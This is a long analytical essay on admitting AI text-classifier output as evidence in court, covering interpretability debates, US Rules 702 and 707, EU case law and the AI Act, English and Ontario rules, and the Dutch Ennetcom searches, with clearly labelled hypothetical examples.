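Zeng and colleagues give the example of two fan-fiction passages by the same author. The readable similarity was 0.20, below the threshold of 0.5, so the features alone gave the wrong answer. The network added a correction of 0.82, which raised the total to 1.02 and reversed the decision. They call the interpretability confidence of 0.59 (1.20/2.02) moderately high, although the decision depended entirely on the correction.

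The measure gives high values because it counts from −1, the lowest possible similarity. If the features gave no evidence either way (*s* = 0) and the network added 0.8, the confidence would be 0.56. An expert could then tell a court that the system's finding was "56% interpretable" when it came wholly from the network. Reporting *s*, *r* and whether the correction changed the decision would be clearer.

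The list of features can also mislead. The system shows five of more than 600 features, and after a same-author decision it picks ones that are unusual in general but similar in the two texts. For the fan-fiction pair, these included frequent passives and a lack of commas. Anyone can find these features in the passages, but the system chose them because they fit the decision. The other side should ask for the features on which the texts differ most.

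The correction itself remains unexplained, because nobody can follow how the network combines the readable features with its own vectors. When Zeng and colleagues replaced Gram2vec with another set of readable features, those features alone scored 0.59 on Reddit, and the combination still scored 0.80. They regard this as evidence that the technique is robust. It also suggests that the network can make up for whatever the readable features lack, in which case much of the accuracy comes from the part that nobody can read. Zeng and colleagues describe their experiments as preliminary.

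### Whether to require a readable model

Garrett and Rudin, a law professor and a computer scientist, argue that governments should have to justify any use of an opaque model in a criminal case. They made a similar argument about forensic tools in *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (2023). Rudin argued against black-box models again in an August 2026 AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*.

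Advocates of directly explainable models first argue that these models are often no less accurate than complicated ones. Studies have repeatedly found that short, readable models predict reoffending as well as complicated ones do, possibly because many different models predict such a noisy outcome about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

Their second argument is that people can check a readable model's result in their own case. Police and court records contain many errors, and a typing mistake can change a risk score. In Broward County, Florida, officials apparently spent years using a parole score to judge the risk of releasing people before trial, although the same company made a separate score for that purpose. A defendant could not tell from a good average error rate that his own file contained such a mistake.

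Forensic scientists who build statistical systems tend to put testing ahead of ease of explanation. In *The opacity myth*, Morrison, Basu and colleagues (2022) argue that developers do understand their own machine-learning methods. They accept that judges and jurors are unlikely to understand them, but argue that this is also true of much other expert evidence. In their view, a court needs to know whether the system has been tested under conditions like those of the case, and whether it worked well enough. They think an expert should use the best method available, even if another is easier to explain.

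Morrison (2022), in *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*, calls such testing the only way to know how well a system performs in a case. He also wants methods to be transparent, by which he means that others can obtain a full description, and potentially the data and software, and repeat the work. A BERT classifier with published weights could meet that standard, although Garrett and Rudin would still call it a black box. Morrison compares transparent methods with human examiners, who often give wrong accounts of how they reached a conclusion and whose judgement nobody can rerun.

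Both camps support independent testing. Garrett (2024), in *AI and Rule 702*, wants people independent of the developer to test every AI system used in criminal cases, on realistic materials. In *Input Regarding AI and Criminal Justice* (2024), researchers asked the US government for both independent testing and readable models, though their submission concerns predictive AI, not large language models. The camps disagree about whether a well-tested system must also be readable.

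### What the evidence from text supports

Garrett and Rudin's accuracy argument is weaker for text because it rests mainly on data that fit in a table, such as age and number of convictions. They write that neural networks are currently the best technique for raw data, in which they include large bodies of text. They point to readable neural networks for images, such as one that identifies a bird by comparing parts of its picture with stored examples. But success with bird photographs is not evidence that readable networks would work as well on coded messages. Babic and Cohen (2023) also warn that interpretable models can involve a real loss of performance.

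The results for text vary with the task and the neural model. In the test of threatening messages by Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins, a method that ignored word order was only two points behind BERT but 16 behind the best large language model. In the study of Japanese blogs, one transformer did better than the best method based on counting and the other did worse. Zeng and colleagues found a gap of 0.09 on Pikabu and 0.21 on Reddit. To support a vendor's claim that an opaque model is necessary, or a defendant's claim that a readable one would do as well, someone therefore has to train both on the same data and test them on texts like those in the case.

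Testing can miss a shortcut, such as flagging messages because they are short. An expert could find that shortcut in a readable model as a large weight on length, which supports Garrett and Rudin's second argument. But a readable model can also be inaccurate. As Garrett and Rudin acknowledge, a judge can see how many points a worksheet gives each factor without knowing how accurate the worksheet is.

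Morrison is therefore more persuasive about the minimum a court needs, since a readable model that hasn't been tested has no known error rate. Garrett and Rudin are right that a test alone leaves a defendant with little to check in his own case. Their argument for a readable model is strongest when the accuracy gap between it and an opaque model is small, and a party that wants to use the opaque model should have to show how large the gap is.

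### Choosing by use

For triage, the police should usually choose the model that finds the most threats for the same amount of reading. Suppose two classifiers each flag about 1,090 messages, and the neural one finds 90 of 100 real threats while the word-weight model finds 84. Finding six more threats matters more than being able to read how the model reached its result, because officers judge every flagged message themselves. The police could also run the word-weight model with little extra effort and read a sample of the messages that only it flags, which may include threats the neural model missed.

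Parties selecting documents in litigation can measure recall and precision on a sample, so they have less need to read the model. If a readable model performs about as well as a neural one, it is the better choice, because the other side can check its weights for obvious gaps, such as a project's code name with no weight. If the neural model finds clearly more of the relevant documents, fuller disclosure usually matters more than readable weights.

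When the output is itself evidence against someone, the expert should start with a readable method that has been tested on similar texts. The defence can then check each feature in the disputed text and recalculate the result. If a neural method is clearly more accurate on such texts, the expert can offer it alongside the readable one, with test results for both. If the two methods support opposite conclusions, the expert needs to tell the court.

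## Meeting the legal tests for machine evidence

Suppose a classifier gives the message "he sleeps tonight" a score of 0.90, and a prosecutor offers that score as evidence that the sender was planning a murder. Depending on the court, she may have to explain how the classifier produced the score, prove that the classifier is reliable, or both. If she used the classifier only to find the message and offers just the message as evidence, she has to prove who sent it and what it means, but she usually doesn't have to prove that the classifier works.

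| Legal rule | Must someone explain the output? | Must someone prove reliability? |
|---|---|---|
| US Rule 702 | An expert must connect the method to the conclusion | Yes |
| US proposed Rule 707, May 2026 draft | Ordinarily, through an expert | Yes |
| EU ruling on automated decisions | Yes, to the person affected | Outside the ruling |
| EU AI Act | For some decisions based on high-risk systems | Developers must test accuracy |
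| English presumption about computers | No | Only if there is evidence of a fault |
| Ontario draft rules | No general duty | If the judge requires it |

### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs expert testimony in US federal courts, and many states have a similar rule. The party that calls the expert must show that, more likely than not:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury,
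- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data,
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods, and
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to check the reliability of scientific testimony before a jury hears it. It suggested asking whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, what standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. Judges can adapt this list. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge need not admit an opinion that is connected to the data only by the expert's word.

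None of the Daubert factors requires an account of what happened inside a model. The prosecutor's expert could rely on the hypothetical validation test, in which the classifier found 90 of 100 known threats and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages. She would have to show that the test messages resembled those in the case and that the police used the same version of the model. General acceptance of transformers wouldn't help her much, because it doesn't show that this classifier works on this group's slang.

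She would also have to tell the jury what a score of 0.90 means. In the invented collection of a million messages, only about 4% of the messages scoring near 0.90 were threats. If she let the jury take the score as a 90% chance that a message was a threat, she would be misapplying the method. Under Rule 403, the judge can also exclude evidence when the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its probative value.

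Context also matters under the fourth requirement of Rule 702. If the classifier scored the message alone, and an earlier message mentioned the baby's fever, the expert has to justify using the score at all.

Suppose she also testifies that the classifier gave 0.90 because it recognised a coded reference to death. That is a second opinion and needs its own support. It would be much harder to defend under Daubert, because researchers have not measured how often such explanations of a text classifier's output are wrong.

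### Output without an expert

The prosecutor might instead call the officer who ran the program. He could testify that he entered the message and the screen showed 0.90, even if he knew nothing about how the classifier works. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026) explains that Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI, but does not clearly apply to an officer who merely "pressed the button".

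The officer would still have to authenticate the output under Rule 901. One way is to show that the process that produced it gives accurate results. But the judge needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to accept this, a lower standard than Rule 702's "more likely than not". Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify the output in writing, so nobody has to come to court to authenticate it.

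A defence lawyer could object under Rule 701, which bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions based on technical knowledge. The prosecutor would reply that the officer is reporting a number, not giving an opinion. A judge might well reject that reply, but no rule plainly settles the question.

### The 2025 proposal and its critics

The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the original version, described in National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025), "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet the same standards as expert testimony. The committee's parent body approved it for public comment in June 2025 and published it that August. The committee then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

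The American College of Trial Lawyers was among the supporters of proposed FRE 707. Its *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* argues that AI output often works like expert testimony and should face the same scrutiny. According to Furman, many commenters, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, wrote that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

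Most commenters thought "machine-generated" covered too much. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, warned that the rule could make it harder to use location data and surveillance footage, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the law professor Andrea Roth proposed "computer-generated conclusions" instead. That wording would fit the threat score but not the intercepted message itself.

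Others objected to having a new rule at all. Furman reports that a few commenters saw no problem to solve yet and wanted the committee to wait to see how AI develops. *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), a comment from the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF), warned that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony because it might encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360.

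Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Grossman, who studied document review with Cormack, argue that proving AI evidence valid unavoidably takes specialised knowledge and so belongs under Rule 702 (Grimm and Grossman, 2026). They aren't against new rules in general. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) describes two that they had urged the committee to consider, one for cases where a party admits to using AI evidence and one for cases where it doesn't admit this.

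Testimony collected by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) included an argument that Rule 707 should set its own standards for machines instead of borrowing rules written for human experts, even if that took longer. But as Furman points out, the same score would then have to meet different requirements depending on whether it was offered with an expert.

A careful judge could exclude the officer's testimony under the existing rules. But those rules don't clearly require judges to treat a number on a screen as expert opinion, so relying on them means trusting every judge to do so.

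### The May 2026 redraft

At its meeting on 7 May 2026, the committee revised the published version instead of sending it forward. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence", defined as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. An ordinary logistic regression probably meets this definition, so a party could not avoid the rule by choosing a readable model.

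The four requirements still follow Rule 702. The main addition is that a party would ordinarily have to meet them by providing an expert to explain how the system "reliably produced the evidence". In exceptional circumstances, the judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low error rate. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

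"Explain" could mean showing why this message scored 0.90, which the methods in earlier sections often can't do reliably. It could also mean showing why the process tends to give reliable scores, which the expert can do with training records and test results.

The committee's draft note mostly supports the second reading. It advises judges to reject AI evidence in most cases if nobody can explain the process. But a party can overcome this by having an expert show how the machine was trained and prove, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. Testing can therefore make up for a missing explanation, though the party starts at a disadvantage.

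The note attributes the difficulty to machines that have "developed the ability to program itself". That describes the invented classifier poorly. Its score is hard to explain even though its weights stay fixed after training and it would give the same message the same score tomorrow.

To satisfy the redraft, the prosecutor would need an expert who could address the points that the draft note tells judges to consider:

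- whether the training data represent the people in the case, including how the police chose and labelled the messages,
- whether someone validated the classifier in similar circumstances,
- whether the system's records allow others to reproduce or audit the 0.90,
- whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it, and whether the defence has access, and
- whether the defence has enough information about how and why the process works.

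The public register entry for the Dutch threat-to-life model would fall well short of the legal tests for machine evidence because it gives no error rates. Evidence from an officer who had only a printout and a vendor's brochure would also fall well short.

Even if the evidence passed, the jury might not see it properly tested, because the expert could satisfy the judge before the trial and never testify to the jury. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group that works on court rules, asks whether an opponent can meaningfully test such evidence without an expert to cross-examine. The draft note acknowledges the concern and suggests that the opponent could offer its own expert or show inconsistent results, and that the judge could warn jurors not to assume that machine output is reliable. To challenge the invented score,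 the defence might show the jury that "he sleeps tonight, fever's gone" also scored 0.90.

### What the October 2026 meeting changed

The committee wanted technology experts to examine the redraft before another round of public comment. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) describes a plan for a symposium of litigators and technology professionals. The next meeting took place in Boston on 15 October 2026.

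*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee first heard from a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee she did not expect there to be a scientific method for detecting AI-made images in the future. *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (IBTimes UK, 2026) also focused on the warnings from OpenAI and Meta. Those warnings concern a separate draft, Rule 901(c), which covers evidence that a party says is fabricated. The draft would matter for text classifiers if someone offered a score from an AI-text detector to support such an allegation.

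The reports about deepfakes don't establish whether the committee approved or abandoned Rule 707, but the meeting could not have put the rule into force either way. Furman's report states that the redraft must go out for public comment again, and the federal judiciary publishes proposed amendments each August. The committee's parent body next meets in January and June 2027, according to U.S. Courts' *Meetings and Hearings of the Rules Committees*, so publication can't happen before August 2027. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. For now, a prosecutor offering the invented score must satisfy Rule 702 or persuade a judge that it doesn't apply.

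### Bellin's alternative through hearsay

The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different way to close the gap, which is to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The hearsay rule generally stops a witness from repeating what another person told him in order to prove that it was true, but no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Bellin stresses that his change would not exclude all AI statements, since hearsay law has many exceptions. The abstract of his article appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026).

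The proposal would stop the officer from simply repeating the 0.90. The prosecutor could still call an expert, because Rule 703 already lets experts rely on material that would be inadmissible on its own, if others in their field would reasonably do so. The expert would then have to satisfy Rule 702.

Without an expert, the prosecutor would need a hearsay exception. The residual exception in Rule 807 might be the closest fit, because it covers hearsay with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, which a good validation study might supply. But it also requires the statement to be more probative than other evidence she could reasonably obtain. The rest of the conversation would probably reveal more about "he sleeps tonight" than the score does, so she would probably lose.

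Furman's committee considers hearsay law a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's approach works well when an officer repeats a machine's output. For a carefully tested classifier, Rule 702 provides more useful criteria, since a hearsay exception may depend on circumstances that have little to do with error rates.

### The Court of Justice on passenger data

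EU law deals mainly with the rights of the person affected, and each member state largely decides what evidence its criminal courts admit. In June 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union came closest to a rule against opaque models in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19). The case concerned the Passenger Name Record Directive, under which authorities compare airline passengers' data with databases and "pre-determined criteria" to find people who might be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

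The court held that criteria are not "pre-determined" if a self-learning system can change them, or the weight each one carries, without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to know why a program had picked out a passenger. That could deprive passengers of the right to an effective remedy under Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, because they could not properly argue that the result was discriminatory.

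The court was also concerned about error, because in 2018 and 2019 human reviewers had rejected at least five of every six people flagged by the automated checks. It therefore required human review of each match. If a passenger challenges the resulting decision, the judge must be able to examine the grounds and evidence for it, including the criteria and how the program applied them. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at stake.

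This ruling interprets a law about airline passengers, so it does not directly cover a classifier for intercepted messages. The invented classifier also has fixed weights, and people decide when to retrain it, so it does not change its own criteria as the court described. A defence lawyer could still rely on the court's reasoning about opacity, which applies equally to a fixed neural network. Her argument would be strongest if the score had led to a decision against her client and nobody could give another reason for that decision.

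Handing over the weights alone would not meet that argument, because no one can tell from them which criteria the classifier applies. The prosecutor should at least be able to show that an officer read the conversation and reached an independent decision for stated reasons. If the defence alleges bias, the judge could examine the allegation using the classifier's results on edited messages.

### The ruling on automated decisions

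In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 on what a person can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), she had a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The court held that the company responsible must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how much different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then decides how much she may see.

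Suppose an employer's software automatically suspends a worker because the invented classifier scored his message 0.90. The employer could tell him that the software scores messages for threats and suspends anyone whose message reaches 0.80, and that his message would have scored 0.15 if it had said "eats" instead of "sleeps". That explanation would probably meet most of what the ruling requires. It would not show that the classifier is accurate, and he would have to dispute its accuracy separately.

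The same right rarely applies to police triage. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, and an officer who reads a flagged message usually makes the decision. But the officer must have a real part in that decision. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the court treated a score as an automated decision because the company receiving it relied on it heavily.

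Police work on criminal offences also falls outside the GDPR. A separate law, Directive 2016/680, generally bans solely automated decisions that seriously harm a person unless national law allows them with safeguards, including human intervention. Its list of what people can learn from the police omits the GDPR's clause on the logic involved in automated decisions. Its preamble mentions an explanation of the decision as a safeguard, so a defendant can argue for one, but with a weaker legal basis than the customer in Austria had.

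### What the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems and lists the uses that count. It does not cover every text classifier that police or lawyers use:

| Use of a text classifier | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Police rank intercepted messages for reading | Often outside, but depends on purpose and profiling |
| Police assess a person's risk of becoming a victim | High-risk |
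| Police assess whether a piece of evidence is reliable | High-risk |
| Police predict a person's offending solely from profiling or personality | Prohibited |
| A judge uses it to help interpret facts or law | High-risk |
| A party selects documents to disclose in a lawsuit | Outside the judicial category |

The police may use a threat-to-life model to protect potential victims, but it is hard to classify because it scores messages, whereas the Act refers to assessing a person's risk. Even a listed use is not high-risk if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. This exception does not cover profiling, which means automatically evaluating a person's characteristics or behaviour. A developer could argue that scoring "he sleeps tonight" evaluates only the message, and a defence lawyer could reply that it evaluates the sender.

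It is also unclear whether authorship comparison counts as assessing evidence. Checking whether a signed statement is genuine seems to count, but comparing an anonymous email with a suspect's writing creates new evidence, which is not quite the same as assessing it.

Developers of high-risk systems must manage the quality of their training data, keep technical documentation, test accuracy and design the system so that people can interpret and oversee its output. When a decision significantly harms a person, Article 86 gives them the right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation need not describe the model's internal calculation. EU or national law can restrict this right.

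The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties in the table, but the EU moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus. Existing systems intended for public authorities may have even longer, because the original Act gave them until August 2030. A party relying on these duties therefore has to check which date applies and when the system came into use.

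If the duties apply to the invented classifier, its documentation should contain much of what a court would want to know about its training and accuracy. But the Act has no rules on admitting or excluding evidence. A prosecutor could produce every required document and still fail to show that a score of 0.90 proves anything about this message.

### The English presumption about computers

In England and Wales, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required proof that a computer had been working properly before a court could admit its records. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and judges fell back on a common-law presumption that machines work properly unless there is evidence that they don't. This presumption favours the party relying on computer records.

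The Post Office scandal showed how unfair it can be to require defendants to raise evidence of a fault in software they cannot inspect. More than 900 sub-postmasters faced prosecution over account shortfalls shown by Horizon, a faulty computer system. In 2024 Parliament passed a law to overturn many of the convictions.

From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to reform the presumption that a computer was working properly. It distinguished between evidence that software generates and material that it merely records, such as text messages. Under that distinction, the message "he sleeps tonight" would be recorded material and its score would be software-generated evidence. Until a reform takes effect, the defence has to raise some evidence of a problem before the prosecution must prove that the computer was working.

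Even when unchallenged, the presumption that a computer was working properly proves very little about a neural classifier's score. The computer can perform every multiplication correctly and store the right result, yet the score can still be wrong about the sender, because a classifier can misclassify a parent's message without malfunctioning. An English prosecutor could use the presumption to establish that version 2.1 produced 0.90, but would need other evidence to establish what 0.90 means.

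That other evidence would normally have to come from an expert. English criminal courts require expert opinion to have a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. Under the Criminal Practice Directions, judges should consider factors such as data quality, the validity of the methods, and whether the expert has properly accounted for uncertainty. The validation study needed for Rule 702 would serve here too. The defence could answer that study directly with evidence that the classifier also flags ordinary messages about sleeping children.

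### Experts who use AI in England and Wales

A classifier can also influence a case through an expert's report. In early November 2026, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, recommended that experts disclose when AI has produced or informed a significant part of a report. According to *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, who co-chaired the working group, asked experts to start disclosing this immediately.

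Smith expects the declaration to cover the expert's method and confirm that AI was appropriate for the purpose. It would name the tool only in exceptional cases. That might be enough for an expert who used AI to tidy up a summary. But if a linguist relied on the invented classifier to interpret "he sleeps tonight", the other side could not test her result without the name and version of the model.

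The recommendation concerns civil claims and was not yet a binding rule when Smith spoke. Courts can already give less weight to a report that relies on AI. In *Cornwall Council v M* (2026), a family case, an independent social worker used Microsoft Copilot to help write assessments of parents and relatives. The judge could not give the report considerable weight after finding that AI had influenced a significant part of it.

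The court learns from a declaration that there is a question about reliability. The linguist would still need validation results to answer it, and she should be able to defend her reading of the message without the score. Smith worried mainly that experts would let AI replace their own judgement, and cross-examination is a good way to check whether the linguist did so.

### Ontario's draft rules

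Ontario's proposal comes closest to a list of what a party must reveal about a model. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reports that a judge could require a party that acknowledges using AI to identify:

- the system,
- its training data,
- the inputs and prompts, and
- evidence that the output is valid and reliable.

The Civil Rules Committee is particularly concerned about unrepresentative samples and about discrimination that Ontario's Human Rights Code prohibits. Its chair, Justice Peter Lauwers, told Wilbur that the committee had sent an amended draft to the attorney general and expected revised text in November 2026. The proposal is therefore a likely future test, and only for civil cases. An Ontario prosecutor relying on a threat score would have to satisfy the ordinary law on expert evidence in criminal trials.

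The draft could apply if the suspended worker from the earlier example sued his employer in Ontario and the employer offered the 0.90 score to justify his suspension. The employer might have to reveal that the classifier learned from gang members' messages, where "sleep" usually meant death. That would be a serious problem under the heading of unrepresentative samples. To overcome it, the employer would need good test results on ordinary workplace and family messages, but not necessarily a heat map or other explanation of why this message scored so high.

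The draft treats prompts specially because they may reveal a lawyer's strategy. It does not give the other side an automatic right to see them, but the judge can refuse to admit the output if the party keeps them secret. Lauwers gives the example of asking an AI system about an employee's "lack of productivity" instead of his productivity.

The hypothetical prompted system had a similar problem when its instructions described the phone's owner as a suspected gang member. An employer whose prompt described the worker as dangerous should expect to have to disclose that prompt. The employer could run the message again without the description to show that it did not determine the answer.

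## Recording, disclosing and challenging a classifier's use

Several people usually handle a classifier's score before it affects anyone, and each can treat the important decision as somebody else's. Suppose the invented classifier scored "he sleeps tonight" 0.90 and the police arrested the sender, who turned out to be the father of a sick baby. The developer could say that police officers had labelled the training messages. The investigator who set the threshold could say that an officer reads every flagged message. The officer could blame the high score, and the prosecutor could say that she had disclosed everything the police gave her.

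All four statements might be true. To find out what each person actually decided, a court needs records made at the time:

| Person | Decision | Who else they might blame | Record that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which messages to train on | The officers who labelled them | Model version, description of the training data, test results |
| Investigator | The threshold and any prompt | The developer who suggested them, or the officers who check the flags | Each threshold and prompt, with a date, a name and a reason |
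| Reviewer | Whether a flagged message is a threat | The classifier | The decision, its time, and what the reviewer could see |
| Lawyer | What to disclose | The police who made the selection | Every search, and the scores of unflagged messages |

For the invented message, the record might read: "Classifier version 2.1 received 'he sleeps tonight' without earlier messages and gave it a score of 0.90. Investigator B had lowered the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 on 3 March to get more flags. The classifier flagged the message on 4 March at 21:14. Officer C opened it at 21:20 with the score visible, read two earlier messages and marked it a threat at 21:21."

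The defence could work out from this that the classifier would not have flagged the message two days earlier, and that Officer C took about a minute to decide. If the line about the baby's fever was five messages back, Officer C never read it.

Without such a record, people can blame one another after a mistake. In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, after facial-recognition software identified her. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, but she stayed in jail until a judge dismissed the charges on 24 December. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, reports that the software's maker said police must corroborate its results independently. The West Fargo police admitted "a few errors", including their reliance on a partner agency's use of AI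 tools. According to Vagle, it is still unclear how much anyone corroborated the match before the warrant.

### The Ennetcom searches

A Dutch court faced similar questions about ordinary keyword search two years before the Dutch threat-to-life model came into use. Ennetcom was a Dutch company that sold BlackBerry phones with PGP, a common encryption program. In April 2016 investigators seized the data on the company's server in Canada, including 3.6 million messages. They searched the messages with Hansken, the NFI's forensic search engine, which extracts messages and files from seized data and indexes them.

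Communications of the ACM's *Dutch Police Fight Crime by Cracking PGP Phones* describes the search:

1. The police selected the messages in Dutch, which was difficult because they were full of slang and typing errors.
2. They searched for conversations containing any word or nickname on a list. The prosecutor argued that users would avoid words like "kill" and "drugs" and write "put to sleep" and "fruit" instead.
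3. They expanded the list to more than 100 entries.
4. They ran two more rounds of searches.

The best-known defendant was Naoufal F., whom prosecutors accused of involvement in an attempted murder. His lawyer, Inez Weski, objected to both the seizure and the search. According to Bits of Freedom's *Dutch digital investigation* (2017), she compared seizing the server to casting a dragnet over a whole network, which innocent people also used. She also argued that no law provided for a tool like Hansken. She raised questions about quality, including how the data had entered Hansken, whether anyone had edited it, and how accurate the program was.

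David Graus, an independent data scientist, examined the process for the court case. He studied the NFI's documentation, used the Hansken software himself and had two serious doubts. First, the police had selected conversations by a crude method, a somewhat arbitrary list of several dozen words. Graus said that much better methods, which take context into account, were already available. Second, the software lacked documentation. Hansken "produces evidence from data", he said, "but the machine changes all the time". A new version came out every three weeks on average.

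The court accepted the search. On their news site, Hansken's developers welcomed the ruling and called the program merely a tool, with "no influence whatsoever on the information found" (Hansken, 2018). That is true in the sense that the program doesn't rewrite messages, but it does affect which messages investigators can find. In *Eindelijk toegang tot datasets*, defence lawyers de Jonge and Janssen (2021) cite a 2019 case in which an update to Hansken had produced an additional set of messages.

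The judgment against F. dates from 19 April 2018 and concerns an attempted murder, according to de Jonge (2019), who cites it in *Verdedigen in tijden van digitale bewijsvoering*. She adds that the messages the court relied on came from BlackBerrys that police had seized and cracked, not from the server. The ruling therefore approved the server search in principle, but F.'s conviction did not depend on it. In May 2018 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did use server messages as evidence in another case. Communications of the ACM gave a different account of F.'s case, reporting that F. received 18 years in May 2018 for ordering a murder, largely because of the decrypted messages.

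Keyword search is about as explainable as a text classifier can be, but the police can still use it in a way that nobody can check afterwards. Anyone can see that the program selected a message because it contained "fruit". That doesn't show why an officer put "fruit" on the list, which first-round results led the police to add more words, or what the same list would have found in a different version of Hansken.

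The context-based methods that Graus preferred might have answered his first objection, but they would probably have been harder to read than a word list. Without better records, they would have strengthened his second objection. The NFI was cautious about adopting them for a related reason. Erwin van Eijk of the Hansken team said the NFI must validate every automatic search method for forensic use, which is "far from easy".

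### The "only kidding" message

Communications of the ACM also points out that a message such as "Only kidding" can completely change the meaning of an earlier one. The later message contains no criminal slang, so a keyword search is unlikely to find it, and a threat classifier would have the same problem. The invented classifier might score "he sleeps tonight" at 0.90 and "only kidding" at 0.02, so only the first would reach an officer. The suspect may remember the second message but have good reason not to mention it, because he would have to admit the account was his.

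A random sample will probably miss a single message that helps the defence. If the police read 3,000 of a million messages, the chance that the sample includes that message is 0.3%. Finding it requires a targeted search. The police should at least read the whole conversation around each flagged message, and the defence needs to be able to search the rest, since the sender of a threat may have taken it back in a different chat.

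Dutch defence lawyers had trouble getting that access. De Jonge and Janssen call the case file "a selection of a selection" because the police first extract a dataset for the investigation and then choose messages from it for their reports. To see more, the defence had to argue that the missing material was relevant, which de Jonge calls nearly impossible for someone who hasn't seen it.

Even lawyers who got permission had to visit the NFI in Rijswijk by appointment, and could not print or save anything. They could not bring a detained client, who might have understood the messages better than they did. In Marengo, a large murder case, the dataset contained almost a million messages. Some defendants received a spreadsheet of messages from their own accounts, but the other half of a conversation was often stored in another person's account.

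De Jonge and Janssen argue that European human rights law requires more. In *Natunen v. Finland* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights held that a procedure does not meet fair-trial requirements if the investigating authority itself assesses what may be relevant to the case. On 1 July 2021, a Dutch appeal court ordered prosecutors to give the defence in a murder case the datasets and the software needed to search them. Since 2023, lawyers with permission have been able to search Ennetcom, PGP Safe and EncroChat data from their own offices, according to Hansken (2023). De Jonge, who had criticised the earlier arrangements, welcomed this as a major step.

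Record-keeping has also improved, although not evenly. According to the Nederlands Forensisch Instituut's *Forensische waarborgen in Hansken* (2025), Hansken now records which tools processed each item it extracts, in which versions and order, and which tools failed. This answers much of Graus's second objection.

Hansken sends searches to an audit log only if the organisation using it has switched that function on. It records who wrote a note on a message and when, but it doesn't do this for labels, which investigators can use to mark messages as relevant. A defence lawyer should therefore ask whether the audit log was on. If someone ran a classifier outside Hansken and imported the scores, Hansken would record who added them and when, but the classifier's version and threshold would have to come from records kept elsewhere.

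AI agents, which choose their own next steps, will make this record longer. In *E-Discovery met agents*, Henseler (2026) asks how investigators with huge collections of chats and too little time can keep their work explainable and checkable for a judge. If an agent writes its own search queries, the record should list all the queries in the order the agent ran them, with the results of each. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the agent looked for an innocent reading of "he sleeps tonight".

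### Exculpatory evidence in American cases

American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to disclose evidence favourable to the defendant. Jenia Turner, a law professor, surveyed prosecutors and defence lawyers about using AI to review digital evidence. They reported using it cautiously and selectively, for tasks where they considered the risk low or where human review could reduce it, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Turner on AI Discovery in Criminal Cases* (2026).

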